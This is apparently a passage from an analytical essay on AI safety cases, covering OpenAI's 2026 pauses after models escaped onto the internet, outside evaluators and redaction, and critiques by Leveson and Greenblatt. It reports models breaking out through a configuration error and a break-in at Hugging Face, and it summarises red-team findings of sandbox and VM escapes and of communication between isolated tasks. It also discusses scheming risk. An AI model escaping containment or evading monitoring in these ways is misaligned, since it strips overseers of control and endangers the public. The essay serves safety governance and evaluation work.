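Before the August pause, OpenAI made a wrong assumption about which work was dangerous enough to need monitoring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In effect, OpenAI had used an inability argument to decide where it needed controls. The wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

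OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, already had a rule about when to pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that some experts thought the July models might already have been dangerous enough to trigger it. But the rule takes effect only when somebody decides that a model has met its threshold, and that decision was up to OpenAI, which stood to lose by pausing.

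In August, OpenAI began introducing new controls designed so that compromising a single task or service would not by itself let a model reach the internet. About a month later, a research model got out through a configuration error, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the design failed or the controls had not yet reached that part of the system. This time the company's response was closer to the plan in its guidelines, because a single finding led it to stop work on all its most capable models.

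To find other ways out, OpenAI then had its own agents attack the services it had kept connected for logging, measurement and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them that gave some form of internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the findings.

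OpenAI patched the flaws and decided to keep training offline until it has better safeguards. Moving training offline is the most convincing of its changes, because the safety case no longer depends on a model being unable to misuse an internet connection. Somebody still has to check that the environment is offline. The change also doesn't cover agents in ordinary use, many of which need the internet to do their jobs.

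A company that withdraws a safety argument must also decide what would justify reinstating it. Before restoring access to its long-running model in July, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the company had dealt with the failures it knew about. But it published the result on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, a different kind of failure.

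By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It could also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is fast, but the slow part in June and July was deciding to give the order.

### Outside evaluators and the companies' power to redact

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins. An outside reviewer might have questioned that explanation sooner.

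Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

In November METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the report had understated how much AI research at the company was accelerating. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

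Such an underestimate could affect every review date in a safety case. In the power-cut example, if attackers' tools also improved twice as fast, the cost of an attack would halve every four months instead of every eight. The claim would then expire after 12 months, and a yearly review would leave no margin.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of a reasonable concern that it could help other developers speed up their own research. METR had seen this evidence, but readers can't check whether its estimate follows from it. Five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic stated in its amended share-offering documents that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said this was based on what it expected from future models, so it's unclear whether METR's work influenced the decision.

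OpenAI's arrangement covers more organisations. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. A delay could matter a great deal for a safety case about training, because the run might finish before anyone outside reads about the risk.

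A month earlier, METR's place on this list was less certain. OpenAI had just fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July incident. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three said they believed their dealings with outsiders had been within the scope of their jobs. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors.

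The November agreements partly address them. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and access within an agreed scope may be narrower than that. The firings also show that people named as owners of assumptions can leave, so a safety case should name deputies too.

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* urged governments to help develop a supply of third-party reviewers. Outside evaluators still work with Anthropic and OpenAI only at the companies' invitation.

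### Confirmation bias and the case against safety cases

Some critics doubt that better review can fix safety cases. Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA-Sec, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thought engineers should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

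The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is a well-known example of this bias. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that people involved in the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

OpenAI's written dissent responds directly to this problem. So does listing defeaters, as the August 2026 paper about the fictional RobotCorp did for its own argument. Some AI researchers propose a related idea, the "risk case", which argues that a system is unsafe and which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are wary of it. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Still, a written case against the system seems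 worth having when there is an adversary, because an attacker will be looking for the same weaknesses.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate the July incident, doubts that companies will produce "high-assurance" safety cases. By this he means something like showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. In 2025 he put the chance that they would succeed below 20% if AI that outperforms top human experts arrived within four years.

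Part of his reasoning concerns scheming. Even if all the evidence came out favourably, he could imagine still seeing about a 3% chance that such a model was scheming. Getting from there to 0.25% requires:

3% / 0.25% = 12

One researcher estimated that safeguards would have to reduce the risk from scheming twelvefold. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction and stay competitive. Someone who thought scheming was less likely would need much less from the safeguards, but no existing test could settle the disagreement.

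Greenblatt also worries about tests that would count towards a safety case if the result were good but wouldn't change anyone's behaviour if it were bad. Requiring a specific action for each warning sign would partly fix this, provided the company takes that action. He would rather researchers collected evidence about risk than set out to argue that a model is safe.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism echoes a long-standing complaint among safety engineers about "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They propose rebuilding AI safety cases on established practice. Developers would identify hazards before building a model, make design decisions that reduce them, and keep revising the safety case until they retire the model. For example, a developer might change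 the training data so that the model learns less about chemical or biological weapons, or consider whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read before adopting it.

By this standard OpenAI's guidelines are an improvement, because they start during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into separate ones for different stages, since decisions at one stage affect the others. They think an organisation's safety culture matters more as models become more capable. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, took a similar view when he resigned, writing that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

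The proposal answers Leveson's objection better than Greenblatt's. Evidence gathered early in a project can change the design, and the people who produce it have less reason to defend a system that doesn't exist yet. But careful development doesn't by itself reveal whether a model is scheming, and Greenblatt expects the evidence on that question to be insufficient.

It also doesn't solve the problem of competition. Greenblatt expected that a company unable to make a high-assurance safety case would need to pause for many years, and that it wouldn't do so alone. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't contradict him, because they lasted about two weeks each, apart from the run it kept on hold.

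OpenAI has since argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal that every developer show adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.
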